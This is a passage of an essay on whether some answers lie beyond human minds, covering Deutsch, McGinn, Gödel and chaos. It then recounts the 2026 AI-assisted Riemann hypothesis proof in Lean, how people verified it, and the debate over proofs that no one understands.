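None of this shows that fewer agents would have failed. OpenAI has not reported a second run with a smaller group, and its own Euler result took nearly 100 agents about 50 hours, or at most 2.5 working years in total. Perhaps 100 agents would have solved Navier–Stokes too, given a few more weeks. The new model may also have mattered more than the number of copies, and 10,000 agents running an older one might have found nothing. To separate the two effects, someone would have to run both the new model and an older one on the problem, with groups of different sizes, and count how often each combination succeeds.

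## Whether some answers lie beyond every human mind

The agents that solved Navier–Stokes wrote in ordinary language and built on published papers, so a large enough group of people could presumably have done the same work eventually. Some thinkers believe that people could eventually solve every problem that has an answer. Others believe that the human mind, like any animal's, has limits that more time would not remove. If they are right, a machine with a different kind of mind might know answers that it could never explain to us.

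### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be explained. He was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. The online discussion *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply. If our brains lack only speed or memory, Deutsch writes, computers can supply it, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something that no machine could supply, then Rees is saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural.

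This reply is too quick, because Rees could accept that everything has an explanation and still doubt that we could follow all of them. Deutsch gives a fuller argument in *David Deutsch*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel. He says that a brain can run any program, given enough time and memory, and that we can use any faster computer to speed up our own thinking. If aliens had special brain tissue for a concept we lack, that tissue could only be another kind of computer, which exchanges signals with the rest of the brain. We could build a device that produced the same signals and connect it to our own brains.

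On software, Deutsch believes that humans made a "jump to universality", like the one from Roman numerals to the digits 0 to 9. Roman numerals run out of letters for very large numbers, but the ten digits can express every whole number, so no other system can express more of them. Deutsch thinks that the ability to create explanations is similar, and that a true artificial intelligence would have the same ability as we do. It might be faster or have more memory, but it could not understand anything that humans could never understand. On this view, a quality superintelligence is only a speed superintelligence with a larger memory.

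Deutsch accepts some surprising consequences. When Patel asks about the fifth or more of Americans who read too poorly to find the expiry date on a driving licence, Deutsch answers that, apart from people with brain damage, nothing in their hardware prevents them from learning quantum computing. He even guesses that an ape could have a human intellect if somebody rewired its neurons in the right way.

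Patel objects that identical twins who grow up in different families get very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of 0.8, which suggests that people differ in hardware. Deutsch replies that the cause might be something in how parents treat children that nobody has thought to measure. This reply is weak because it could explain away almost any result. A better reply would be that an IQ test compares what people can do in an hour or two, while his claim is about what they could eventually understand.

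### Minds with a fixed reach

The linguist Noam Chomsky illustrates the opposite view with a rat in a maze. *Cognitive Capacity*, a blog post about an interview with him, explains that rats can learn very complicated mazes, but not one that requires a right turn at every prime-numbered branch (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). More training does not help, because rats cannot form the concept of a prime. Chomsky thinks that some questions are as far beyond us as the prime-number maze is beyond a rat. He calls these "mysteries" and calls questions that people are equipped to solve "problems". The philosopher Jerry Fodor held a similar view.

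Another philosopher, Colin McGinn, defined the idea in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A type of mind is "cognitively closed" to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Such a mind may still recognise that there is a question. McGinn imagines a mind whose ideas are all copies of what it has perceived. It could see ice melt and wonder why, but could never arrive at the idea of an atom.

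McGinn thinks we are in this position with consciousness. He is sure that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces experience, but he argues that introspection cannot reveal this property, because it does not show how experience depends on the brain. Studying the brain does not reveal it either, because our senses show us only things arranged in space, and he cannot conceive of any spatial arrangement that would explain an experience. He argues that we cannot reach the property through theory either, because scientists introduce unseen properties to explain what they observe, and they never need consciousness to explain anything they observe in a brain.

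If McGinn is right, greater general intelligence would not help. He writes that our descendants will fail, however large their brains become, as long as they base their concepts on perception and introspection. A mind that could solve the problem would have to think about brains and consciousness the way we think about numbers, and he leaves open whether such a mind is possible. On his view, running faster or in more copies would not give a machine the answer. A language model might have no advantage over us, because it learns its concepts from human writing.

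Bostrom's concept of quality superintelligence relies on the same comparison with animals, but he claims less than McGinn. Because he refers only to what humans cannot do in practice, he could accept Deutsch's view that nothing is closed to us in principle. *Superintelligence 5* points out that this kind of gap is hard to measure because, although we know what it means for a mind to be ten times faster, it is not obvious what it would mean for one to be ten times better.

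### Computing an answer and understanding it

Deutsch's claim about hardware is correct in a limited sense. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out the steps of any program, including a language model. But if the model needs 10^11 operations for each token and the person does one a second without resting, the first token will take about 3,200 years. If the model is translating a sentence into Mandarin, the person will then have one token of the translation and know no more Mandarin than before.

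The philosopher John Searle used a similar example, the Chinese room, to argue that computers do not understand language. Whether or not he is right about computers, someone can compute an answer without understanding it. A participant in the discussion of Deutsch's book objects that Deutsch never equates computing with understanding, since he treats explanation as a separate kind of universality. That seems right, but it weakens Deutsch's case. The mathematics of computation shows only that people can run every program. To argue that they can also understand every explanation, Deutsch relies on the jump to universality, which he admits nobody can yet explain.

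In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), an essay on his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly notes that all general-purpose computers are equivalent if they have unlimited time and memory, but no real computer has either. People have limited time and memory too. Someone who read 240 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 2.5 billion words in 60 years. If the shortest explanation of something ran to ten billion words, no one could read it in a lifetime, however clear each sentence was.

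Working memory is a tighter limit, since people can keep only about four items in mind at once. They get around this by grouping several items into one. Someone who has studied algebra treats "quadratic equation" as one item, although a beginner needs several steps to follow it. Grouping has let people understand very complicated things, but it works only if the subject divides into parts that make sense on their own. Nobody knows whether every subject does. The weights of a large language model may not, since nobody has found a short account of how they all work together.

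Deutsch would answer that we can add memory to our brains. One of his critics in the online discussion accepts this and says that an enlarged version of himself might understand anything. But he doubts that this future self could explain it to him as he is now, any more than he could explain the mathematics behind semiconductors to his kindergarten self. So even if we can add hardware to our brains, it would not follow that humans as they are now could understand everything. In the comparison that Genewein and colleagues propose, the humans have only the technology of 2010, so an answer that people could understand only with enlarged brains would count as one they cannot reach.

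### The record of closure claims

Philosophers have been wrong about the limits of human understanding before. McGinn himself mentions John Locke, who concluded in the seventeenth century that we could never have a true science of matter, because our ideas of matter come from perception. In 1835 Auguste Comte said that people would never learn what the stars are made of. Less than 30 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen showed how to identify the elements in the Sun from its light. Neither Locke nor Comte foresaw how people would overcome the limits of their concepts, in Locke's case, or their instruments, in Comte's.

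People can sometimes use one mental ability to get around the limits of another. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, the publisher of a book by the two linguists describes Moro's experiments on languages that are "impossible" for the brain. In one, German speakers learned both real rules from foreign languages and invented rules, such as putting the word for "not" after the third word of every sentence. A brain area important for language became more active as they mastered the real rules, but not the invented ones. They seem to have treated the invented rules as puzzles, which they could solve with abilities outside the language faculty.

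Michael Vlerick and Maarten Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that McGinn confuses two meanings of "understand". People may have a true theory of something without grasping it intuitively. In quantum mechanics, for example, a particle can be in two places at once. Perhaps nobody can picture this, but physicists can use equations to predict what will happen. McGinn's evidence is mainly that every account of consciousness leaves us baffled. At most, this suggests that the true theory would also baffle us, but we might still find and test it.

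This objection works against McGinn's appeals to bafflement, but less well against his argument that the way people form theoretical concepts would prevent us from even writing the theory down. That argument assumes that people can only extend concepts they got from perception or introspection, yet McGinn accepts that mathematical concepts seem to come from neither. Vlerick and Boudry add that they have not ruled out that some things are closed to us. Asier Arias Domínguez (2019), in *La clausura cognitiva permanece abierta*, calls closure an intuition rather than an argument and says it fits the history of ideas badly.

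Nobody has a clear example of a closed question, but we should expect that even if there are many, because a closed question looks the same as a merely hard one to people who cannot solve it. We know the rat has a limit because we know about primes and can watch it fail. A machine might one day give us comparable evidence about ourselves. Suppose it predicted which brain states go with which experiences far better than any human theory, and several generations of gifted students failed to learn how it did so. That would be much better evidence of closure than we have now, though not proof.

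### Intelligence is not one ladder

Comparisons with rats and chimpanzees suggest a scale on which some minds are higher than others. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, Kelly denies that such a scale exists. He says that no scientific evidence supports any ranking of a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it hid several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly sees intelligence as many separate abilities, and concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He also expects trade-offs, because engineers cannot make one machine the best at everything. He notes that after 200 years of industry, no single machine can do every physical task better than an average person.

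Kelly is right that a single number would leave out a lot. But a mind that does better than another on every task is ahead of it, even without a common scale. Suppose a machine and a person are equally likely to do better on each of ten unrelated tasks. The machine will lead on all ten only about one time in a thousand. If it instead has a 99% chance of doing better on each task, it will lead on all ten about 90% of the time. Kelly's point is therefore strong when two minds are close in ability but weakens as the gap grows.

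Yudkowsky and Soares make this reply with examples in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, another supplement to their book. Humans build particle accelerators, develop drugs and write novels, and mice and chimpanzees can do none of these. They argue that we can see this difference without defining intelligence, just as people made fire before they understood combustion. A squirrel's memory for acorns does not help it compete with us at anything we care about.

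Kelly also asks what evidence we have that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. Chess and Go programs are some evidence, because they play far better than the best humans at games people had studied for centuries. No such evidence exists yet for intelligence across every task, but a machine only has to be ahead on one question to know an answer that people cannot find.

### A question that no program can always answer

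Vlerick and Boudry count something as cognitively closed only if the obstacle lies in the mind itself. Some questions are out of reach for other reasons, such as what lies beyond the edge of the visible universe, which no one can observe, whatever kind of mind they have. Mathematics has similar limits, and they apply to machines too.

The halting problem is to find one method that correctly determines, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such method exists. Even for a single short program, the answer can be very hard to find. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A short program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stop if it finds an exception. Anyone who knew whether this program stops would know whether Goldbach was right.

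To see why no such method exists, suppose that somebody has written a program H that takes any program and its input, and always reports correctly whether that program will stop. We can then write another program, D, that takes the text of a program P and does the following:

1. It uses H to find out whether P would stop if P received its own text as input.
2. If H reports that P would stop, D runs forever.
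3. If H reports that P would run forever, D stops.

When D is given its own text, it runs forever if H reports that it will stop, and stops if H reports that it will run forever. H is wrong either way, so H cannot exist. The proof does not depend on speed, memory or how H works, so it also applies to a superintelligence that runs on a computer.

The theorem rules out a method that works for all programs, but people and machines can still settle many individual cases. In 2024 an online collaboration finished determining which of the roughly 17 trillion possible five-state Turing machines, which are very simple programs, stop when started on a blank tape. The longest-running machine that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. A more capable mind could settle more cases than we have, but no program could settle them all.

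### True statements without proofs

Kurt Gödel had found a related limit in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and fixed rules for deriving theorems from them. Gödel showed that if a formal system is consistent (it never proves both a statement and its opposite), can express ordinary arithmetic, and has proofs that a program can check, then there are statements about whole numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove.

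Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program stops. It follows that any formal system that proves only true statements must leave some true statements about programs unproved. If such a system could settle whether any given program stops, we could solve the halting problem by writing a program that lists every possible proof in order until it finds one that settles the question. Adding the unproved statements as new axioms doesn't help, because the larger system has gaps of its own.

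The same reasoning shows that some proofs must be extremely long. Suppose we had a formula that took the length of any theorem and gave a maximum length for its shortest proof. We could then find out whether a program stops by checking every text up to that length for a proof that it does. If we found none, the program would never stop. This would again solve the halting problem, so no such formula exists. For any reader with limited time, some theorems take only a few lines to state but have no proof short enough to read. Gödel noted in 1936 that stronger axioms can shorten some proofs enormously, but the stronger system will have other theorems with very long proofs.

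This helps to reconcile the two sides of the argument. Even if people and machines are universal in Deutsch's sense, a machine that can handle proofs a thousand times longer may know theorems that people cannot prove for themselves, though it will have a limit too.

### The attempt to exempt humans

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961) that Gödel's theorem shows people can do what no machine can, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in two books, in 1989 and 1994. Gödel showed how to write, for any formal system F of the kind he considered, a statement G that amounts to the claim that F cannot prove G. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G, and so G is true. Lucas argued that a person can see that G is true, while a machine that reasons by the rules of F cannot prove it. He concluded that no such machine is equivalent to a human mind.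 Penrose concluded that the brain must use physical processes that no computer can simulate.

Stevan Harnad remarks in *Chomsky & Penrose on the Explicable and Inexplicable* that Penrose and Chomsky both argue from their own experience at the frontier of a subject, but in opposite directions. Chomsky was impressed by the limits of the human mind, and Penrose by an insight he thought no computer could have.

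Most logicians and philosophers reject the argument, mainly for a reason Hilary Putnam gave in 1960. The person can prove that if F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the person must know that F is consistent, and nobody knows how to establish this for a system complicated enough to represent all of a mathematician's reasoning. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to tell him it contained a contradiction.

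Turing had given a more general reply in 1950. He accepted that any particular machine has limits, but said that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has none. C. H. Whiteley illustrated the point in 1962 with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas cannot say so without contradicting himself. This doesn't show that other people have a kind of mind that he lacks.

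Lucas answered that people are not inconsistent in the way a machine would be. A formal system with one contradiction can prove anything, including that 0 = 1, while people who find a contradiction in their beliefs give up one of those beliefs. But a programmer can write a program that revises its beliefs too.

Penrose gave a more careful answer in his 1994 book. Suppose I knew that the formal system F captured all my mathematical reasoning. I trust my reasoning, so I would also trust F, even after adding the assumption that I am F. I could then see that the Gödel statement for this enlarged system is true. The enlarged system cannot prove that statement, although it is supposed to capture everything I can work out from the assumption that I am F. Penrose infers that no such F exists. David Chalmers replied in a 1995 review that the faulty assumption is that I know my own reasoning is sound.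 He argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a machine.

The AI proofs of 2026 show that a machine can solve a Millennium problem without whatever special insight people may have. They do not settle this dispute, because Lucas and Penrose never denied that a machine can find proofs within a formal system.

### Weather

Some questions about the physical world have answers that no mind could work out in advance. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz repeated part of a computer simulation of the weather, typing in 0.506 where the computer's memory had held 0.506127. The difference between the two runs doubled about every four simulated days, and by the second month they no longer resembled each other. This sensitivity to tiny differences is called chaos.

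If an error e doubles every d days, it reaches a size E after

d × log2(E/e) days.

With Lorenz's figures, an error of 0.000127 takes about 52 days to reach 1. Measurements a thousand times more accurate would add only 40 days, because each doubling of the error halves the remaining accuracy.

The real atmosphere is harder to predict, as Lorenz showed in 1969. Errors in small eddies double much faster than errors in large storms, so each improvement in measurement gains less time than the one before. If the first improvement adds five days to a forecast and each later one adds half as much as the one before, all of them together will never add more than ten days. Meteorologists usually put the limit for forecasting a particular day's weather at about two weeks.

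A faster or better mind would not remove this limit, because the missing information is in the air, where no one can measure every eddy. Deutsch similarly distinguished prediction from understanding when Patel asked him whether some problems are insoluble. If the laws of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, he said, we could not make every prediction, but we could still understand the function's properties and therefore the laws. Meteorologists know the equations that govern the air very well, but to predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, neither they nor a superintelligence can do much better than look up how often it rains there at that time of year.

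## The Riemann hypothesis and answers certified before anyone understands them

With the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians are in the opposite position to meteorologists. Since November 2026 they have had very strong grounds for believing it, because computers have checked a proof, but nobody can yet explain why it is true.

### What the hypothesis claims

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer as numbers grow. There are 25 primes up to 100 and 78,498 up to a million, so their share falls from 25% to about 7.8%. Near a large number n, the share of primes is roughly 1/ln n, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up 1/ln n for every n from 2 to a million gives about 78,627, which is 129 too many. The Riemann hypothesis sets a limit on how large this error can become.

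In 1859 Bernhard Riemann linked the error to the zeta function,

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + ...

Leonhard Euler had already shown that this sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − 1/p^s), for each prime p, so the function carries information about the primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which have a real part and an imaginary part, like the two coordinates of a point on a map. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. It also has infinitely many other zeros, called non-trivial, and Riemann conjectured that they all have real part ½, which would put them on one vertical line.

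Each non-trivial zero adds a wave to the exact formula for the number of primes up to x. If the zero has real part β, the wave's height grows roughly as x^β. When x is a trillion, x^(1/2) is a million and x^(3/4) is a billion, so a single zero with real part well above 1/2 could make the estimate of the number of primes much less accurate.

Computers have confirmed that about the first 12 trillion non-trivial zeros lie on the line. This is weaker evidence than it seems. The estimate for the number of primes up to x is also too high at every x anyone has tried, yet John Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low infinitely often. Mathematicians think this first happens at a number with more than 300 digits.

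### Claude's partial result in August

By 2026, mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the non-trivial zeros lie on the critical line. In August, Anthropic announced that an unreleased research version of Claude had raised this bound to 67.2%.

Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. When Sumner asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner mostly sent messages such as "keep going". The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, which would take a person about 1.3 working years to produce at the pace of inner speech.

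Claude had found a new way to combine published results. In 1973 Hugh Montgomery developed methods for studying how the zeros are spaced, but the methods worked only if the Riemann hypothesis was true. Other mathematicians later removed that assumption. Claude combined their work with a paper that Enrico Bombieri published in 2000, and its new step was to treat the zeros on and off the critical line together. It also downloaded 54 papers to check whether anyone had already found the result. Two Anthropic mathematicians, including Levent Alpöge, then examined the argument.

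Anthropic did not expect these techniques to lead to a proof of the full hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford agreed, saying in Scientific American's *No, AI didn't just solve the thorniest problem in math* that he saw "no pathway" from them to the real problem. Even a figure of 100% would not have proved the hypothesis, because 100% of an infinite set can still leave exceptions. Perfect squares make up 0.1% of the whole numbers up to a million, but only 0.0001% of those up to a trillion. In the limit, 100% of whole numbers are not squares, although there are infinitely many squares.

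### What Alpöge and Claude each did

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website saying he had discovered a proof "working with Claude". He had used an internal version of the model for about six weeks. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, reproduces much of the note. The note's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November, and Mowshowitz describes its first entry as an OpenAI announcement about a "Stepanov determinant". The work may therefore have started from something another company had published.

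In 1969, the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov found a short proof of an easier version of the Riemann hypothesis. That version concerns how many solutions certain equations have in arithmetic modulo a prime, where numbers wrap round like hours on a clock. Suppose an equation has N solutions, and someone can build a polynomial of degree d that is zero at each of them with multiplicity m. (For example, (x − 3)^5 has a zero of multiplicity 5 at x = 3.) A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros if we count each one as many times as its multiplicity. So N × m is at most d, and N is at most d/m. For a given degree, a higher multiplicity therefore gives a tighter limit. If d is 1,000 and m is 10, the equation has at most 100 solutions.

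This is hard to apply to ordinary whole numbers because multiplicity depends on derivatives, which measure how fast a function changes, and whole numbers have no obvious derivative. Alpöge had seen two ideas work together in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to a similar situation in the full problem. This led them to try chains of theta lifts. A theta lift starts from an automorphic form, a highly symmetric function that number theorists use to encode facts about numbers, and produces another with a different group of symmetries. In the new argument, each lift in the chain takes the place of one unit of multiplicity.

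Claude proposed a chain of √X lifts for an argument about the primes up to X, or a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this was one of tens of such suggestions, and that he had put them on the right line but "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

Alpöge acknowledged that he had not mastered higher-rank automorphic forms, according to IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026). The Hindustan Times reports a footnote in which he warned that his summary of Claude's parts of the argument "might make zero sense". Some early accounts, including Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), repeated a claim that the work had produced more than 250,000 pages. Alpöge later apologised for that figure, which the International Business Times describes as a joke.

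This account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude and published it a day after the company's stock-market debut. He has called the cynical reading of the timing false. His account is at least specific, and he gives himself a real part in the work. The Cornell mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse" in a New York Times report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

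### How Lean works

Alpöge did not publish a conventional paper. He released the proof as Lean code, 17,374,215 lines of it in 175,187 files.

Leonardo de Moura began Lean at Microsoft as a tool for finding faults in software. Mathematicians took it up after he released it in 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*. In Lean, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of A and a proof of B. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. More complicated proofs combine such pieces, and Lean checks that the pieces fit, much as other programming languages stop a programmer from adding a number to a word.

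A small part of Lean called the kernel does this checking. The rest of Lean, and any person or AI who uses it, only supplies objects for the kernel to check. If Claude writes a step that does not follow, the kernel rejects the file, regardless of how Claude came up with the step or how confident it was.

The kernel is a program and could have a bug. As the Hindustan Times explains, people have therefore written versions of it in several programming languages, because the same mistake is unlikely to appear in all of them.

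A file can pass Lean's kernel without proving the Riemann hypothesis. Its writer could define a different function and name it "zeta", or add an axiom that amounts to the hypothesis. Lean also has a placeholder, "sorry", that lets a programmer leave a gap in a proof. The people who checked Alpöge's files had to rule out all three.

### How people checked 17 million lines

Within a day of the release, volunteers had tested the proof in enough ways for the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) to declare "full confidence" in it. Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics built by Lean users, already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll described that statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), 20 months before Alpöge's announcement, so nobody could have worded it to suit his proof.

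The volunteers wrote a separate file that contained only this statement and used only Mathlib. Two independent programs then compared the statement with the theorem at the end of Alpöge's files and found them identical. The communities' announcement of 21 November shows that the Hindustan Times was wrong to report, after 24 November, that nobody outside Alpöge's team had yet confirmed that the code proves the real hypothesis.

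*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes the search for hidden assumptions more fully. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology documented most of that search on a public page. A text search of the files found no "sorry" and no new axioms. The final theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these allow Lean to treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, to treat related objects as one, and to choose an element from any non-empty collection. The Mathlib files in Alpöge's archive matched the official ones byte for byte.

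So that the code could not interfere with the checking, volunteers exported the proof as plain data and ran the checkers on that. According to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*, a second build on an isolated machine produced a byte-for-byte identical export of more than 61.5 billion bytes. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* reports that a checker called nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, in little more than three. A third, lean4lean, initially reached its step limit on five of the files but passed them after Sutherland raised the limit. Con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false theorem, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

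The sources differ on whether Lean's official kernel had finished checking the exported proof. The communities' statement lists it among the programs that had. Maier reports that on the morning of 22 November it had accepted every file separately but was still checking the whole export. The difference matters little, because four other kernels had accepted the proof by then.

Another test came from an inequality that Guy Robin showed in 1984 to be equivalent to the hypothesis. For every whole number n above 5,040, the sum of the numbers that divide n must be less than

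e^γ × n × ln(ln n),

where e^γ is about 1.781. For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312 and the limit is about 39,878. Volunteers combined Alpöge's proof with existing Lean code to derive this inequality for all such n, and the result passed its own full check. If the formal statement had been a weaker claim in disguise, this would probably have failed.

The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for a family of similar functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, but not for the wider families that mathematicians often include under that name. Michael Rubinstein, at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science. Sutherland put the chance that something was wrong at "approximately zero".

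People could not have done this by reading. At one line a second and 2,000 hours a year, looking at every line would take about 2.4 working years. At a minute a line, which is still quick for mathematics, it would take about 145. Nanoda took 28 minutes, or more than 10,000 lines a second. The code also has no comments, and nothing explains which of its roughly 819,000 theorems and lemmas matter.

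### Whether he should have released it

In the New York Times report, Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, called it "frankly completely outrageous" that Alpöge had published a proof without fully understanding it. Mathematicians expect the author of a proof to be able to answer questions about it. When the author cannot, other people have to explain the proof, though the author has already received the credit for coming first.

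Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, replied in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post on his blog Persiflage. He asked whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. He thinks Conrad's standard comes from a time when a proof could exist only if its author understood it, and that proof and understanding are now separate. Calegari tells his students that understanding is the goal, but he did not think Alpöge was claiming credit in the traditional sense.

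Calegari borrowed an image from another mathematician, Daniel Litt, of a library that contains every possible book. Alpöge had taken the book with the proof off the shelf, and now everybody could try to read it. When a reader objected to this wording, Calegari agreed that it wrongly suggested a lack of agency, and added that he did not know how to judge the achievement. The reader had a point, because almost every book in Litt's library is nonsense, as is almost everything that Ashby's cubic centimetre of air produces. Alpöge and Claude had to find the right book before Lean could check the proof.

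Another reader pointed out that mathematicians accept the classification of finite simple groups even though nobody understands the whole proof, which runs to thousands of pages by about a hundred authors. The comparison is only partly fair, because specialists wrote each part of that proof and understood their own part, and Alpöge cannot say the same of his proof.

Calegari has the better argument on whether to publish. Withholding the proof would not have helped anyone understand it, and Alpöge was honest about its condition. But Alpöge could have made it much easier to study. On 24 November he admitted that the code "is full of garbage" and that he should have cleaned it up first.

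### What mathematicians gain from knowing that it is true

Maynard told the New York Times that mathematicians "really wanted to know why it was true". Hardly any of them had doubted the conclusion, so they learn little from a proof that only confirms it.

They do gain something, because thousands of published theorems assume the hypothesis or its generalised form. In 1976, Gary Miller described a fast test for whether a number is prime, but his proof that it always gives the right answer assumed the generalised hypothesis. The version that Alpöge and Claude proved is enough for Miller's test, so the test no longer depends on an unproved conjecture, and people can rely on it without understanding the 17 million lines.

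In March, Terence Tao told an interviewer that mathematicians prize problems like this one partly because solving them seems to require a new kind of mathematics, or a connection between two areas that nobody has linked before. After the proof appeared, he said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it. *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*, in The New Indian Express, quotes him comparing it to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the land barren. The same article recalls a 1994 essay in which William Thurston argued that the measure of mathematicians' success is whether they help people think more clearly, not how many theorems they prove.

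Tao's verdict may not last. If Alpöge's description is right, the proof carries the idea of multiplicity over to the whole numbers, which is the sort of connection Tao had in mind. Specialists may learn a great deal once they can follow it. Litt more carefully judged that the proof is almost certainly correct and that no human understands it yet.

Rubinstein has posted a draft that explains some of the methods, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Alpöge has promised a proper account and expects most of his argument to turn out to be unnecessary. By December, no journal had published a complete human-readable version of the proof, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. Its president, Martin Bridson, told the BBC that the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era".

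### The four-colour theorem

Mathematicians have already faced a proof they could not check by hand, that of the four colour theorem. In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Alfred Kempe published an earlier proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. Careful human readers can therefore miss an error for a long time, even in a short paper.

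Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved the four-colour theorem in 1976. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. A computer then took more than 1,000 hours to show that if a map contains any of these arrangements, a four-colouring of a certain smaller map can be extended to the whole map. The smallest map that needs five colours therefore cannot exist, so four colours are enough for every map.

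Many mathematicians disliked Appel and Haken's proof because, as Maynard says, it gave them the answer without a satisfying explanation. But Appel and Haken understood the argument. They had planned it, and they used the computer for a long list of similar checks that any patient person could have done one at a time. The Riemann proof is a more extreme case. Alpöge planned only part of it, and he does not understand some of the ideas that make the rest work, so the gap is in the reasoning as well as the calculation.

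In the 1990s a team of four reduced the list in the four-colour proof to 633 arrangements, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier finished checking the whole proof in Coq, a program similar to Lean. But half a century after Appel and Haken, nobody has found a proof short enough to check by hand, which is a reason for caution about Alpöge's prediction that his argument will shrink. His code is unedited output, though, and probably contains far more waste than Appel and Haken's proof did.

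### Masullo's proof and whether people could have found one

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Alessandro Masullo released a 940-page draft, *The Music of the Primes*. Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok* reports that he had worked on it for nearly 12 years, since the first year of his doctorate at Stanford, and had planned to spend another. Conrad, his former supervisor, had been reading it for months. Masullo used no AI, partly because he did not trust an AI system with his ideas. He aimed to cover a wider family of functions than Alpöge's proof does.

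If Masullo's argument works, it will be the clearest evidence that people could have proved the hypothesis without a machine. It is not a proof yet. On page 522 he left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie, which is what the hypothesis is about. He says the paper is not ready to submit.

Experts disagree about the draft's prospects. Conrad calls it credible and without major gaps. He has read it more closely than most people, but he also supervised its author. Ravi Vakil, the Stanford mathematician who posted the draft, added about eight hours later that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models. He took no position on whether the strategy is sound. Calegari has never met Masullo, but he recalls hearing around 2017 that Masullo was claiming proofs of several other famous conjectures, and everything he heard made him doubtful.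 But he gives little weight to the AI reports, because ChatGPT often describes easily fixed errors as serious.

Without Masullo's draft, the main evidence that people could not have found a proof is that they had failed for 167 years. That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because for most of that time nobody had the tools that Alpöge and Claude used. Stepanov's method dates from 1969, and much of the theory of automorphic forms is also recent. Someone who started in 2026 with those tools might have needed only another few decades. Tao had suggested in October that a solution might come around 2050, though from people and AI together.

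The length of the proof is a better argument. Understanding AI estimates that its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code people had ever written. One person writing a line a minute would need 145 working years, so nobody could have produced this proof alone. At that rate, a team of 145 could write it in a year if they knew what to write. Alpöge believes a much shorter proof exists, and if so, a single mathematician might have found it.

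It is also unclear how much of the achievement belongs to Claude. In August, a person with no training in the subject gave it the whole hypothesis, and it produced only the partial result. In the autumn, an attempt with an expert number theorist succeeded. The expert's guidance or improvements in the model could explain the difference. To find out, Anthropic could give the autumn version to someone like Sumner, without access to the proof, and see how far it gets.

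### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

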